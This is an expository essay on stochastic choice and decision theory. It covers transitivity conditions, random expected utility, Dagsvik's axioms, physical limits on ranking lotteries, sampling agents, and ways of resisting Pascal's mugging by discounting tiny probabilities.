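- Moderate stochastic transitivity: P(L, N) > min{P(L, M), P(M, N)}, unless all three probabilities are equal.
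- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(L, N) ≥ max{P(L, M), P(M, N)}, with > in place of ≥ if the first two probabilities are both above 1/2.

If the first two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, the third must be above 0.5 under the weak condition, above 0.6 under the moderate one and above 0.8 under the strong one.

The strong condition is too strict, although it looks natural. In an example that He and Natenzon trace to Leonard Savage and Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a child can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child would always take the bicycle with the bell over the one without, so strong transitivity implies that the child must always take it over the pony too, even though a bell doesn't make a bicycle much easier to compare with a pony.

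Choices between lotteries follow the same pattern. In a 2012 experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, 21 students chose between a safer and a riskier lottery, which the experimenters had adjusted so that each student chose each one about half the time. A third lottery was slightly better than the safer one in both prize and probability. Students chose it over the safer lottery 95% of the time but over the riskier one only 78% of the time. These rates satisfy the moderate condition but violate the strong one.

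He and Natenzon prove that, for a finite set of options, choice probabilities are moderately transitive if and only if they fit the formula

P(L, M) = F((u(L) − u(M)) / d(L, M)).

Here u gives each option a value, the distance d measures how different two options are, and F is an increasing function with F(x) = 1 − F(−x). A given gap in value is harder to detect between dissimilar options.

The formula comes close to describing a sampling agent. An average of n draws from L has mean EU(L) and variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the lottery's utilities. If the averages followed a normal distribution, the agent would choose L over M with probability

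Φ(√n · (EU(L) − EU(M)) / √(σ²_L + σ²_M)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This fits the formula, with the combined spread of the two lotteries as the distance. Such an agent would pick the option with the higher expected utility more than half the time in every pair, so it could never choose in a circle.

Real averages are only roughly normal. For an 80% chance of 4 against a sure 3, the normal formula gives 89% at a hundred draws, which matches the exact figure. At three draws it gives 59%, while the exact figure is 51%. This discrepancy produces the cycles, which occur only when the lotteries are so lopsided for the number of draws that the option with the higher expected value doesn't usually win.

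Strong transitivity fails even when the normal formula is accurate. With a hundred draws, the agent takes a 75% chance of 4 over a sure 3 slightly more than half the time, and always takes the sure 3 over a sure 2.90. But it takes the gamble over the sure 2.90 only 72% of the time, because the gamble is hard to compare with either sure amount, while the two sure amounts are easy to compare.

An agent can violate weak transitivity without ever being confused about what it wants. Suppose someone ranks holidays differently in three equally common moods: beach, city, mountains in the first; city, mountains, beach in the second; and mountains, beach, city in the third. They pick the beach over the city two-thirds of the time, and they pick the city over the mountains and the mountains over the beach just as often, even though their ranking is transitive on every occasion.

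A weaker test allows for changing moods. No single ranking can put L above M, M above N and N above L, so the probabilities of these three choices can't add up to more than 2. The holidaymaker's total is exactly 2. The sampling agent's total for the dice cycle is 15/9, about 1.67. The agent can never fail this test, because its estimates put any three lotteries in some order each time it draws. An observer therefore has to offer mixtures to distinguish a sampling agent from a person whose moods change, since choices among three unrelated lotteries can't separate them.

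### The theorem for random tastes

Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, worked out exactly which choice probabilities can come from an agent with random tastes. They consider menus, meaning finite sets of lotteries, and a rule that gives the chance that the agent picks each lottery from each menu. Four conditions matter:

- Monotonicity: adding lotteries to a menu never raises the chance that the agent picks one that was already there.
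- Linearity: mixing every lottery on the menu with the same lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.
- Extremeness: the agent never picks a lottery that is a mixture of other lotteries on the menu.
- Mixture continuity: if every lottery on one menu is mixed with every lottery on another, the distribution of the lotteries chosen changes continuously with the proportions.

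The theorem is that a choice rule meets all four conditions if and only if some probability distribution over utility functions produces it. On each occasion, the agent draws a utility function from that distribution and picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. None of the conditions mentions transitivity, and the holidaymaker satisfies all four.

One direction of the theorem is easy to check for linearity. For any utility function,

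EU(pL + (1 − p)N) − EU(pM + (1 − p)N) = p · (EU(L) − EU(M)).

The right-hand side has the same sign as EU(L) − EU(M). Every utility function that favours L over M therefore also favours the L mixture over the M mixture, and the chance of drawing such a function hasn't changed. Extremeness holds because a mixture's expected utility lies between those of its parts, so the mixture can never be the only best option. (The theorem assumes that exact ties have probability zero.)

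The converse is harder to prove. Each lottery on a menu is best for a certain set of utility functions. The proof assigns that set a probability equal to the chance that the agent picks the lottery, and uses the four conditions to show that a set arising from several menus gets the same probability from each.

With three outcomes, an observer can infer the distribution of utility functions from the agent's choices. If the outcomes are 0, 3 and 4, with utility scaled so that u(0) = 0 and u(4) = 1, only v = u(3) can vary. The agent chooses a gamble that pays 4 with probability q and 0 otherwise over a sure 3 when q is greater than v, so the share of occasions on which it takes the gamble is the probability that v is below q. For example, a person might value money at face value on 80% of days, giving v = 0.75, and by its square root on the rest, giving v = 0.866. This person never takes the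 gamble when q is below 0.75, takes it 80% of the time when q is between 0.75 and 0.866, and always takes it when q is above 0.866. These frequencies determine the person's choice probabilities for every other menu of lotteries over 0, 3 and 4, apart from exact ties.

The one-draw sampling agent takes the gamble with probability q. To an observer who saw only that, it would look like an agent whose v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. But the theorem's further predictions based on that description are wrong. If q is 80% and both winning chances are halved, an agent with random tastes would still take the gamble 80% of the time, but the sampling agent takes it 55% of the time.

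The one-draw agent also violates extremeness. Suppose the menu contains a sure 3, an 80% chance of 4, and an even mixture of the two, which pays 4 with probability 0.4, 3 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Someone with random tastes has no reason to pick the mixture, since one of its ingredients is always at least as good. The one-draw agent picks it 29% of the time. Extremeness is a more disputable requirement of rationality than linearity, because a person who deliberately randomises might want the mixture for its own sake. The sampling agent, however, picks it because of a lucky draw.

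The agent does satisfy monotonicity. Adding a lottery to the menu doesn't change the agent's estimates of the others, so it can lower their probability of being chosen but can't raise it.

### When noisy estimates satisfy linearity

Agents with random estimates usually violate linearity because mixing shrinks the difference in expected utility without shrinking the noise in proportion. The simplest case is the logit rule, P(L, M) = 1/(1 + e^(−b(EU(L) − EU(M)))), where b measures how sensitive the agent is to differences in expected utility. Let b be 5 and utility equal money. The 80% chance of 4 is worth 0.2 more than the sure 3, so the agent chooses it 73% of the time. Dividing both winning chances by four reduces the difference to 0.05 and the choice probability to 56%. Dividing them by a hundred reduces the choice probability to barely above 50%.

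The sampling agent's majority choice can reverse because its separate draws from the shared lottery don't cancel. This never happens with the logit agent, because its noise affects both options equally.

Some random estimates do satisfy linearity. Consider a diner with fixed tastes who knows the odds that a restaurant will have each dish, but misremembers how good the dishes are. If the diner uses one set of misremembered utilities throughout a choice and calculates correctly with them, the choice probabilities are the same as for someone whose tastes vary in the same way, so Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions can't distinguish the two. Linearity therefore tests whether the randomness is in the values of the outcomes or in the evaluation of the lotteries, and an agent can pass this test while constantly misjudging what is good for it.

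A sampling agent could also pass some tests of linearity by simplifying the problem before sampling. Suppose it has a quarter chance of playing the option it chooses, and otherwise gets nothing. If it notices that the quarter chance applies to both options, ignores it and samples only between the original two, it will take the gamble 80% of the time, as it did before the scaling. If it sees only the final probabilities, 20% against 25%, it can't simplify the problem this way and takes the gamble half the time.

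### Independence with a fixed utility function

Linearity is a demanding version of the independence axiom for random choice. *Axiomatization of Stochastic Models for Choice under Uncertainty* (Dagsvik, 2006) proposes less demanding conditions for an agent that has stable goals but misjudges lotteries. The agent's individual choices may violate expected utility theory, as long as they don't depart from it systematically over many repetitions. The conditions can also describe a large population in which each person chooses once.

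Two of the conditions translate the axioms on continuity and independence:

- Archimedean condition: if P(L, M) > 1/2 and P(M, N) > 1/2, some mixture of L and N beats M more than half the time, and M beats some other mixture of L and N more than half the time.
- Independence condition: if P(L, M) ≥ 1/2, then P(pL + (1 − p)N, pM + (1 − p)N) ≥ 1/2 for every N and p.

Dagsvik adds weak stochastic transitivity and derives a version of the von Neumann-Morgenstern result for choice probabilities. There is a utility function such that the agent picks L over M at least half the time exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The result determines which option the agent usually picks but not how often, so an agent could pick the option with higher expected utility 51% or 99% of the time.

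To pin down the frequencies, Dagsvik uses a condition that Gérard Debreu introduced in 1958. It requires that P(L, M) ≥ P(N, O) if and only if P(L, N) ≥ P(M, O), which is what one would expect if each lottery had a score and choice probabilities depended on differences between scores. Combined with the Archimedean and independence conditions, and a technical condition that rules out gaps in the probabilities, it yields

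P(L, M) = K(h(EU(L)) − h(EU(M))),

where K is a continuous, increasing function with K(0) = 1/2, and h is any increasing function. The function h can make the agent more sensitive to differences among good lotteries than among poor ones, or the reverse.

This freedom allows Allais-type answers. The first Allais choice is between a sure million (A) and option B. The second is between C and D, which are A and B with an 89% chance of a million removed from each. Suppose the utilities of nothing, one million and five million are 0, 1 and 1.05. Then A's expected utility exceeds B's by 0.005, and C's exceeds D's by the same amount. With the logit form of K and h(x) = 220x², the agent picks A over B 90% of the time but C over D only 56% of the time. If its two answers are independent, it gives the Allais answers, A and D, 40% of the time and the opposite pair, B and C, 6% of the time. Its answers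 therefore tilt strongly towards the Allais pattern, even though it always picks the option with higher expected utility more often than the alternative.

This can explain the effect only in a minority of choices because, as Dagsvik points out, the majority never switches. If the agent usually prefers A, it must also usually prefer C, so with independent answers the chance that it picks both A and D can't exceed one half. In Slovic and Tversky's experiment, 17 of 29 subjects picked A and D. That is more than half, but the sample is too small to settle the matter, because if every subject had a 50% chance of picking that pair, 17 or more would do so about 23% of the time.

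A stronger independence condition removes this freedom. It requires that if P(L, M) ≥ P(L′, M′), the same inequality holds after all four lotteries are mixed with N in the same proportion. Dagsvik proves that h must then be a straight line, so choice probabilities depend only on differences in expected utility. The agent now chooses A over B exactly as often as C over D. But when two winning chances are both scaled down, the difference in expected utility shrinks, so the agent's choices still move towards 50%. The condition allows this because, unlike linearity, it preserves only the order of choice probabilities and not their values.

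Dagsvik later showed in *Stochastic models for risky choices* (2015) that some of these axioms are equivalent to ones Blavatskyy published in 2008, and that weaker axioms yield some of the same results.

The different kinds of agent compare as follows:

| Condition | Random tastes | Logit with fixed utilities | Sampling agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Can fail | Holds | Fails |
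| Dagsvik's independence | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Linearity | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Extremeness | Holds | Fails | Fails |

The last two columns differ because the logit agent's errors are symmetrical and cancel out over many choices, while the sampling agent's bias towards the likelier winner persists.

### Can a physical agent rank lotteries at all?

These axiom systems allow random choice. DRMacIver's *Physical and Topological Limitations to Rational Choice* (2018) argues that random choice is unavoidable, because no physical agent could have the complete ranking that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem describes.

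Suppose an agent judges, for every pair of lotteries, whether the first is better than, worse than, or equal to the second. It bases each judgment on finitely many observations, each accurate only to within some margin. If it judges L worse than M, it must judge every pair close enough to L and M the same way, because it can't distinguish those pairs from L and M using the observations it made.

As M gradually changes into L, the agent's answer starts as "worse" and must end as "equal", because the agent is then comparing L with itself. The unbroken run of "worse" must therefore end at some point. But whatever answer the agent gives at that point, it must also give just before and just after. If the answer there is "worse", the run continues a little further. If it is anything else, the run had already ended a little earlier. Both cases contradict the run ending at that point, so the answer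 can't change, and the agent must have answered "equal" from the beginning. The same argument works for every pair, so the only complete ranking such an agent can have is total indifference.

The rule must be constant because it is a continuous function from the pairs of lotteries, which form a connected space, to a discrete set of three points.

The argument depends on the agent having to answer when two lotteries are exactly equal in value. DRMacIver notes that a physical agent could rank lotteries if it knew in advance that it would never face a tie. It isn't clear where that knowledge would come from, and the continuity axiom relies on ties.

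*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) makes an older argument of the same type, about the time a decision takes. It considers the donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay. Suppose the donkey's position after an hour depends continuously on where it started, and that if it starts at either bale, it stays there. Then from some starting points in between, it hasn't reached either bale after an hour, or after any other fixed time. Lamport concludes that nothing can turn a continuous input into a discrete decision within a fixed time, so either the decision must allow intermediate results or the time must be unlimited.

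The three-answer argument doesn't apply to an agent with unlimited time. If the agent keeps measuring until it can tell which lottery is better, it will eventually rank every unequal pair correctly. It will never finish if the lotteries are exactly tied, but then the choice doesn't matter. The wait usually isn't long. Lamport describes the same problem in computer circuits that must decide whether a signal has arrived. With a proper design, the chance that the circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time, so a short extra delay makes a failure to decide less likely than an ordinary breakdown. An agent with finite precision and a deadline therefore can't rank lotteries perfectly, but it can rank them very well.

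The argument also applies only to agents that have to measure the probabilities. Someone who reads "80%" on a card receives a discrete input, and a rule can give entirely different answers to 80% and 81%. As Lamport explains, digital computers work because the voltages they read normally fall into two ranges with nothing in between. Much of the experimental literature on the axioms uses written probabilities. A commuter judging two roads from experience is closer to the agent DRMacIver has in mind.

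### Conditions for a continuous agent

DRMacIver's remedy replaces the three answers with a choice probability that can take any value from 0 to 1 and varies continuously with the lotteries. Lamport's argument still partly applies, because it covers noisy mechanisms too. Random vibration is as likely to keep a balanced ball from falling as to knock it off. A noisy agent still has to act on each occasion, and there is always a small chance that it won't have decided by the deadline. The assumption that P(L, M) and P(M, L) add up to 1 leaves out that chance.

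In a second post, DRMacIver suggests six conditions for a rational agent of this kind:

1. P(L, M) = 1 − P(M, L).
2. Always-chosen preference is a partial order.
3. If P(L, L′) and P(M, M′) are both 1/2, then P(L, M) = P(L′, M′).
4. As a growing share of L replaces M in a mixture of the two, the chance of choosing L over the mixture moves in one direction only, and moves strictly unless it is constant.
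5. Between two certain outcomes, the agent either always chooses the same one or chooses each half the time.
6. P(L, pM + (1 − p)N) is at least the smaller of P(L, M) and P(L, N).

DRMacIver presents these conditions as a first attempt and suspects that they are too weak, but they still exclude the sampling agent. With one draw, the agent meets every condition except the third. It chooses an even chance of 4 over a sure 3 half the time, so the third condition requires the two to be interchangeable. But the agent chooses the gamble over a sure 3.5 half the time and never chooses a sure 3 over a sure 3.5.

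With three draws, the fourth and sixth conditions fail as well. In 50.7% of choices, the agent takes a sure 3 over a 79% chance of 4. If the alternative is instead a mixture that gives 90% of its weight to a sure 3 and 10% to the gamble, the agent takes the sure 3 only 43% of the time. Most samples from the mixture contain at most one draw from the gamble, and a single such draw usually pays 4. When the mixture becomes 100% sure 3, the probability of taking the sure 3 rises to 50%. The fourth condition forbids this fall and rise, and the sixth forbids the drop below both 50% and 50.7%.

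The post describes an agent that sometimes gives up comparing two lotteries and tosses a coin. If it gives up with probability a, it picks the better lottery with probability 1 − a/2. As long as a falls continuously and strictly as the gap in expected utility widens, this is a case of Dagsvik's formula with a straight-line h, so the agent satisfies even the strong independence condition.

That conflicts with DRMacIver's claim that independence can't hold in any meaningful sense for a continuous agent. The proof takes an always-chosen L, mixes L and M with a growing share of N, and tracks the choice probability

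f(p) = P(pL + (1 − p)N, pM + (1 − p)N).

Since f is continuous and f(0) = P(N, N) = 1/2, for any ε > 0 there is a p > 0 at which f(p) is within ε of 1/2.

At this step, the distance between f(p) and one half becomes smaller than ε. The post says that f(p) itself does, but that doesn't follow. For the one-draw agent choosing between 4 and 3, each mixed with 0, f(p) is 1/2 + p²/2, which never falls below one half. The corrected proof still rules out independence when preference means always being chosen, but it doesn't rule out Dagsvik's version, which concerns only which option is chosen more often.

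The corrected proof implies that if f has the same value for every p above 0 and approaches 1/2 as p approaches 0, then that value is 1/2. An agent whose choice probabilities are both linear and continuous in this sense therefore has P(L, M) = 1/2 for every pair, as if it tossed a fair coin for every choice.

### Two meanings of continuity

Gul and Pesendorfer's agents satisfy linearity and a continuity condition without tossing a coin in every choice. The two results are compatible because their continuity conditions apply to different things.

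Suppose a person has random tastes, with v equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For any r above 0, this person chooses a chance 0.8r of 4 over a chance r of 3 with probability 0.8. At r = 0, both options become "nothing for sure". DRMacIver tracks the probability of picking the option listed first, which jumps from 0.8 to 0.5 at r = 0.

Gul and Pesendorfer track which lotteries the person ends up with. At r = 0.01, the person gets a 0.8% chance of 4 on 80% of occasions and a 1% chance of 3 on the rest. As r shrinks to 0, both lotteries approach "nothing for sure". At r = 0, that is the only lottery on the menu, so the person picks it with probability 1. The distribution over lotteries therefore has no jump at r = 0. The 0.8 jumps only because one lottery is still labelled the "first option" after the two have become identical.

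The sampling agent is continuous in the opposite sense, since its choice probability for any labelled pair is a polynomial in the lotteries' probabilities and so never jumps. But its choices from a larger menu can jump. Suppose a menu offers a sure 3, a ticket with an 80% chance of 4, and another with an 80.01% chance of 4. The one-draw agent draws from each ticket separately and takes the sure 3 only if neither pays, which happens about 4% of the time. If the second ticket's chance falls to exactly 80%, the two tickets count as one option, because a menu in Gul and Pesendorfer's framework is a set of lotteries. The agent then takes the sure 3 20% of the time, so its distribution over lotteries has jumped. Mixture continuity rules this out, because mixing a small share of another menu into this one creates near copies like these. An agent that drew separately for two identical tickets would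 avoid the jump, but its choices would then depend on how many times the menu listed the same lottery.

Mixture continuity does not capture finite precision, and was not designed to. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Supplement to “Random Expected Utility”* (2006) extends the analysis to utility functions that can produce ties, and shows that the four conditions still hold if a further random draw of a utility function breaks the ties. This result covers an ordinary expected utility maximiser with a single utility function. Such an agent switches from never taking the gamble to always taking it as the winning chance passes 75%, the kind of switch that DRMacIver considers physically impossible.

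DRMacIver is right that an agent that has to measure its lotteries cannot be exactly linear. Suppose a person with random tastes can judge each winning chance only to within 0.001. At r = 0.0001, the measurement errors are much larger than the difference between the options, so the person is close to guessing. A wrong guess matters very little there, because both options are almost worthless. At r = 0.5, the same errors hardly matter, and the person still takes the gamble about 80% of the time, while the one-draw sampling agent has already dropped to 55%. Limited precision makes some departure from linearity inevitable near r = 0, but a departure this large at r = 0.5 comes from judging each lottery by a single draw.

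## Sampling and very small probabilities

A small sample usually leaves out very unlikely outcomes, however important they are. An expected utility maximiser has the opposite problem, because a tiny probability can decide its choice if the stakes are high enough. Some people therefore regard the sampling agent's neglect of unlikely outcomes as an advantage.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) gave the problem its name. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. In other versions, the stranger offers a reward. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), Pascal gives a mugger a one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance of being honest. The mugger offers 10¹⁸ days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day to Pascal. The offer's expected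 utility is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal had been more suspicious, the mugger could have promised more.

*Tiny probabilities of great value* uses the name "fanaticism" for the underlying view that, for any certain good and any probability above zero, some prize is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better. An upper limit on utility blocks the mugging, because the mugger can't promise more utility than the limit. But it also means that, past some point, another million happy days add almost no utility.

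In December 2014, a commenter on the forum LessWrong proposed a way to resist the mugger without limiting utility. An agent with bounded computing power can't evaluate its actions in every possible world, so it should draw a finite number of worlds, each with the probability the agent assigns to it, and choose the action that does best in the sample. With more computing power, the sample grows and the agent's estimate of each action's expected utility approaches the true value. But at any realistic sample size, the agent will almost never draw a world in which the mugger keeps the promise.

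The chance that an outcome of probability p appears at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the mugger has a one in ten billion (10⁻¹⁰) chance of being honest and the agent draws 1,000 worlds, the chance that the mugger is honest in at least one of them is about 1 in 10 million. Promising a larger reward doesn't help the mugger, because the size of a reward doesn't affect how often the agent draws it.

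Suppose the mugger wants something worth 1 and promises a reward worth 10¹². The offer's expected utility is 100. In nearly every sample the agent's estimate is 0, and it refuses. In the rare sample that contains the reward, the reward makes up a thousandth of the draws, which is ten million times its true probability, so the estimate is a billion. This happens once in every 10 million samples, so the estimates still average 100. The agent is a fanatic if we go by its average estimate, even though it usually refuses. When it gives in, it is willing to hand over anything worth less than a billion. It also draws a new sample each time, so a mugger who asked once a second would succeed about every four months on average.

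### Why sample at random?

Another commenter objected that a lack of computing power is the wrong reason to refuse the mugger. The commenter added that if the agent has some other reason, it doesn't need randomness, because it could work out what a sampler would probably do after n draws and do that. The proposer replied that sampling is far faster than exact calculation when there are many unknowns.

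That is a good reason for a limited agent to sample, but it doesn't show that refusing is right. The offer is worth a hundred times its price by the agent's own utility function, so refusing it is an error. With hardware good enough to make about seven billion draws or more, the agent would usually pay.

The objector's alternative amounts to a rule of always choosing the option that the sampler would usually choose. An agent that followed this rule would never pay this mugger and would always answer the same question in the same way. But its preferences would have the same cycles and violations of independence as the sampler's, without the savings in computation that might excuse them.

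Another objection in the same exchange was that an agent can sample without ignoring the mugger. It can draw important outcomes more often than they occur and give each one less weight to compensate, a method called importance sampling. Suppose the agent draws the outcome in which the mugger is honest half the time instead of once in ten billion, and divides the reward by five billion. Each appearance then counts as 200, so the estimate is close to 100 in practically every sample of 1,000 draws, and the agent pays.

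The proposer answered that the agent shouldn't entirely ignore a mugging that has some probability, and that the aim was for the agent almost never to give in. But an agent that uses importance sampling in this way almost always gives in. The proposal works only if the agent samples outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, and an agent that wants accurate estimates has a reason to sample them differently.

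### Real dangers below the sample's resolution

The sampling agent also overlooks dangers that it should take seriously. Suppose it faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost it 1,000,000, and a precaution costing 5 would prevent it. The expected loss is 100, so the precaution is well worth taking. But if the agent draws 1,000 samples, about 90% of the time the catastrophe won't appear in any of them (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), and the agent will do nothing. If the catastrophe appears once, the agent will estimate its probability at 1 in 1,000, ten times the true value, and would pay up to 1,000 to prevent it.

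More draws help in this case because the two probabilities are so far apart. With 100,000 draws per sample, the agent misses the catastrophe in only about one sample in 22,000 and gives in to the mugger in only one in 100,000. No sample size would let the agent distinguish a real danger from an equally likely mugging.

An agent that knows its estimates are unreliable could try to correct for that. Russell gives an example in which Pascal misjudges how honest muggers are. Half the muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell which are which and guesses at random. Each mugger promises just enough to make the offer look worth 1.5 wallets. When Pascal guesses the higher probability, the offer's expected value is only about 0.75 wallets, so he should plan to refuse. When he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise ten thousand times as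 much, which raises the expected value to more than 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore plan to pay the muggers who seem least honest. Allowing for mistakes changes how large a reward is needed to make paying worthwhile, but there is always some reward that is large enough.

The same correction would undo the sampler's resistance to the mugger. An outcome with a 0.3% probability fails to appear in 1,000 draws about 5% of the time, so its absence from a sample is weak evidence that its probability is anywhere near zero. An agent that allowed for this would again have to weigh a small chance against a vast reward.

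### Setting small probabilities to zero

A more direct defence is to treat every probability below some cut-off as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this for the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with an infinite expected payout. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) lists several proposed cut-offs. Buffon's was 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, and Condorcet's was 1 in 144,768. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the utilities involved. Monton's own cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks each person may choose their own. N. J. J. Smith holds that ignoring small probabilities is rationally permissible but not required, and that the cut-off may vary between situations.

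These figures differ by a factor of about 200 billion. Monton's cut-off would not let an agent ignore a mugger with a one in ten billion chance of being honest, while Condorcet's would, but it would also rule out many ordinary precautions. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for ignoring tiny probabilities, that our evidence is sometimes too coarse to estimate them precisely.

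Sotala (2015), in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, tied the cut-off to the length of a life. Someone who accepted one deal a second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals. With a 10⁻²¹ chance of success each time, they would almost certainly never win, so the usual argument that good bets pay off in the long run doesn't apply. Sotala first suggested ignoring a probability if the event would happen less than once, on average, over all the deals of that kind in a lifetime. He acknowledged that this would probably mean not wearing a seat belt. A lower cut-off would avoid that, but he had no principled way to choose one.

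One commenter raised the further problem of an unhealthy diet that adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. Each risk is negligible alone, but together they make some disease likely. Another commenter proposed an "Inverse Lottery" in which 10,000 people each receive $1, except one, who must pay $20,000. People who ignore 1-in-10,000 risks would join it, and the agent with 1,000 draws would join nine times out of ten.

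The diseases show that a cut-off rule depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number from −1 up to some large N. The game is clearly worth playing, but if N is large enough, every result has a probability below the cut-off, so a simple cut-off rule ignores them all.

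A sampling agent can handle both cases without deciding which possibilities count as a single possibility. If N is 998, one draw from the game almost always gives a positive number, and the agent plays 99.85% of the time. If the agent samples whole lives on the unhealthy diet, most of them include some disease, even though each disease is rare.

### Kosonen's versions of the rule

Kosonen tries to find a cut-off rule that avoids such problems. The simplest version, naive discounting, is to maximise expected utility on the assumption that no outcome with a probability below the cut-off will happen. Under this rule, a free ticket with a tiny chance of winning $1 million is no better than no ticket. That violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state and better in some.

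Using the ignored outcomes to break ties solves that case but not others. Suppose the cut-off is 3%, and consider two options:

- A pays $10 with probability 50%, $100 with probability 1%, and otherwise nothing.
- B pays $10 with probability 49%, $100 with probability 2%, and otherwise nothing.

B can be the same as A except that it pays $100 instead of $10 in one state, so B is better. But the rule ignores the $100 prizes and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This makes A worth 0.50/0.99 × $10, about $5.05, and B worth 0.49/0.98 × $10, exactly $5, so the rule ranks A higher. The one-draw sampling agent picks B, but only 50.3% of the time.

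Ignoring unlikely states instead of unlikely outcomes can produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores any state less likely than 2%. Option A pays $1,000 on numbers 1 and 2 and nothing otherwise. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 on number 1 and $1 otherwise. The agent prefers A to B, because a 2% chance still counts and makes A worth $20. It prefers B to C, because it ignores C's 1% chance of $1,000. But it also prefers C to A. C pays different amounts on numbers 1 and 2, so the agent treats them as separate states, each with a 1% chance. It ignores both, and on the remaining numbers C pays $1 and A pays nothing.

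Kosonen compares the following versions. All of them violate independence and at least one form of continuity.

| Version | What the agent ignores | Other principles it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Unlikely outcomes | Statewise dominance |
| Lexical | Unlikely outcomes, except to break ties | Statewise dominance |
| State, pair by pair | States that are unlikely when it compares two options | Acyclicity, stochastic dominance |
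| State, whole menu | States that are unlikely when it compares all the options | Acyclicity across menus, stochastic dominance |
| State, against a baseline | States that are unlikely when it compares an option with doing nothing | Statewise dominance |
| Stochastic | The excess of extreme gains and losses over levels it is likely enough to reach | Avoids the failures in these examples |
| Tail | The best and worst ends of each option's range | Avoids the failures in these examples |

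(Acyclicity forbids circular preferences. Stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer an option that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility, and a better chance of reaching some level.)

The stochastic and tail versions are the most plausible. They add up the chances of doing at least as well as a given outcome, so they also handle Pruss's game, where each individual result is unlikely but the total chance of a good result is not small.

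### Continuity at the cut-off

Suppose the agent ignores any probability below a cut-off of 1 in 1,000. A ticket with exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 1,000,000 is worth 1,000, so the agent prefers it to a sure 10, and prefers the sure 10 to nothing. Continuity requires that the agent also prefer some mixture of the ticket and nothing to the sure 10. But any such mixture, even one with a 99.9999% chance of the ticket, puts the chance of the prize below the cut-off and is therefore worth nothing to the agent, which violates continuity.

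The agent could instead ignore a chance of exactly 1 in 1,000 and count every chance above it. Any chance that counts can then be reduced slightly and still count. But the agent violates the axiom's other wording, which requires some chance of the prize to be exactly as good as the sure 10. No chance is, because every chance above the cut-off is worth more than 1,000 and every other chance is worth nothing.

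Kosonen shows that moving the boundary doesn't stop a rule that ignores unlikely outcomes from violating Continuity, unless the rule gives up statewise dominance. Let D be an option with a negligible chance of a huge prize, a substantial chance of a modest prize, and otherwise nothing. Let E be the same option with the huge prize reduced by a dollar. By dominance, D is better than E. But mixing D with any chance of getting nothing reduces the chance of the modest prize, which the rule doesn't ignore, so the mixture is worse than E. D is therefore better than E, and E is better than nothing, but no mixture of D and nothing is better than E.

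The usually-chosen preferences of a sampling agent satisfy continuity because its choice probabilities change smoothly. With 1,000 draws, a single appearance of the 1,000,000 prize raises the gamble's estimate to at least 1,000, so the agent takes the gamble over a sure 10 whenever the prize appears in its sample:

| Chance of winning 1,000,000 | Expected utility maximiser | Cut-off at 1 in 1,000 | How often the sampler takes the gamble |
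|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Gamble | Sure 10 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | Gamble | Sure 10 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,443 | Gamble | Sure 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Gamble | Gamble | 63% |
| 3 in 1,000 | Gamble | Gamble | 95% |

The sampler is indifferent at about 1 in 1,443, as continuity requires. In general, its usual choice switches where (1 − p)ⁿ = 1/2, which is close to p = 0.69/n, and raising the prize doesn't change that point. So between a sure amount and a small chance of something enormous, the sampler usually chooses as an agent with a cut-off at 0.69/n would.

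The sampler and the agent with a cut-off choose differently when both prizes are very unlikely. Offered a 0.06% chance of an enormous prize or a 0.07% chance of a much smaller one, the sampler takes the enormous prize 59% of the time. An agent whose cut-off lies between the two probabilities always takes the smaller prize, however much larger the other is.

### The kitten and the sandwich

David MacIver, who wrote the posts on physical agents as DRMacIver, had earlier rejected continuity for a different reason. His *On the Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem, Part 1* (2013) considers three outcomes: playing with a kitten, having a sandwich and the destruction of the world. He prefers the kitten to the sandwich, so continuity requires some risk of destroying the world at which the kitten with that risk is exactly as good as a safe sandwich. He doubts that there is one. He would take the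 kitten if the risk were "functionally indistinct from 0" and the sandwich otherwise. Even if an exact point of indifference exists, he thinks the risk at that point is too small to estimate or use.

In the comments, Paul Crowley replied that giving up continuity changes little. Utility would have several levels instead of being a single number. The agent would compare expected utility at the most important level and use the next level only to break ties. MacIver answered that this is a large change, because practically every model built on utility theory represents utility as a single real number.

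Crowley's version also doesn't fit MacIver's example. If the survival of the world has its own level, any difference in risk determines the choice, even one that MacIver would treat as zero. Two actions almost never carry exactly the same risk, so kittens and sandwiches would hardly ever affect the choice.

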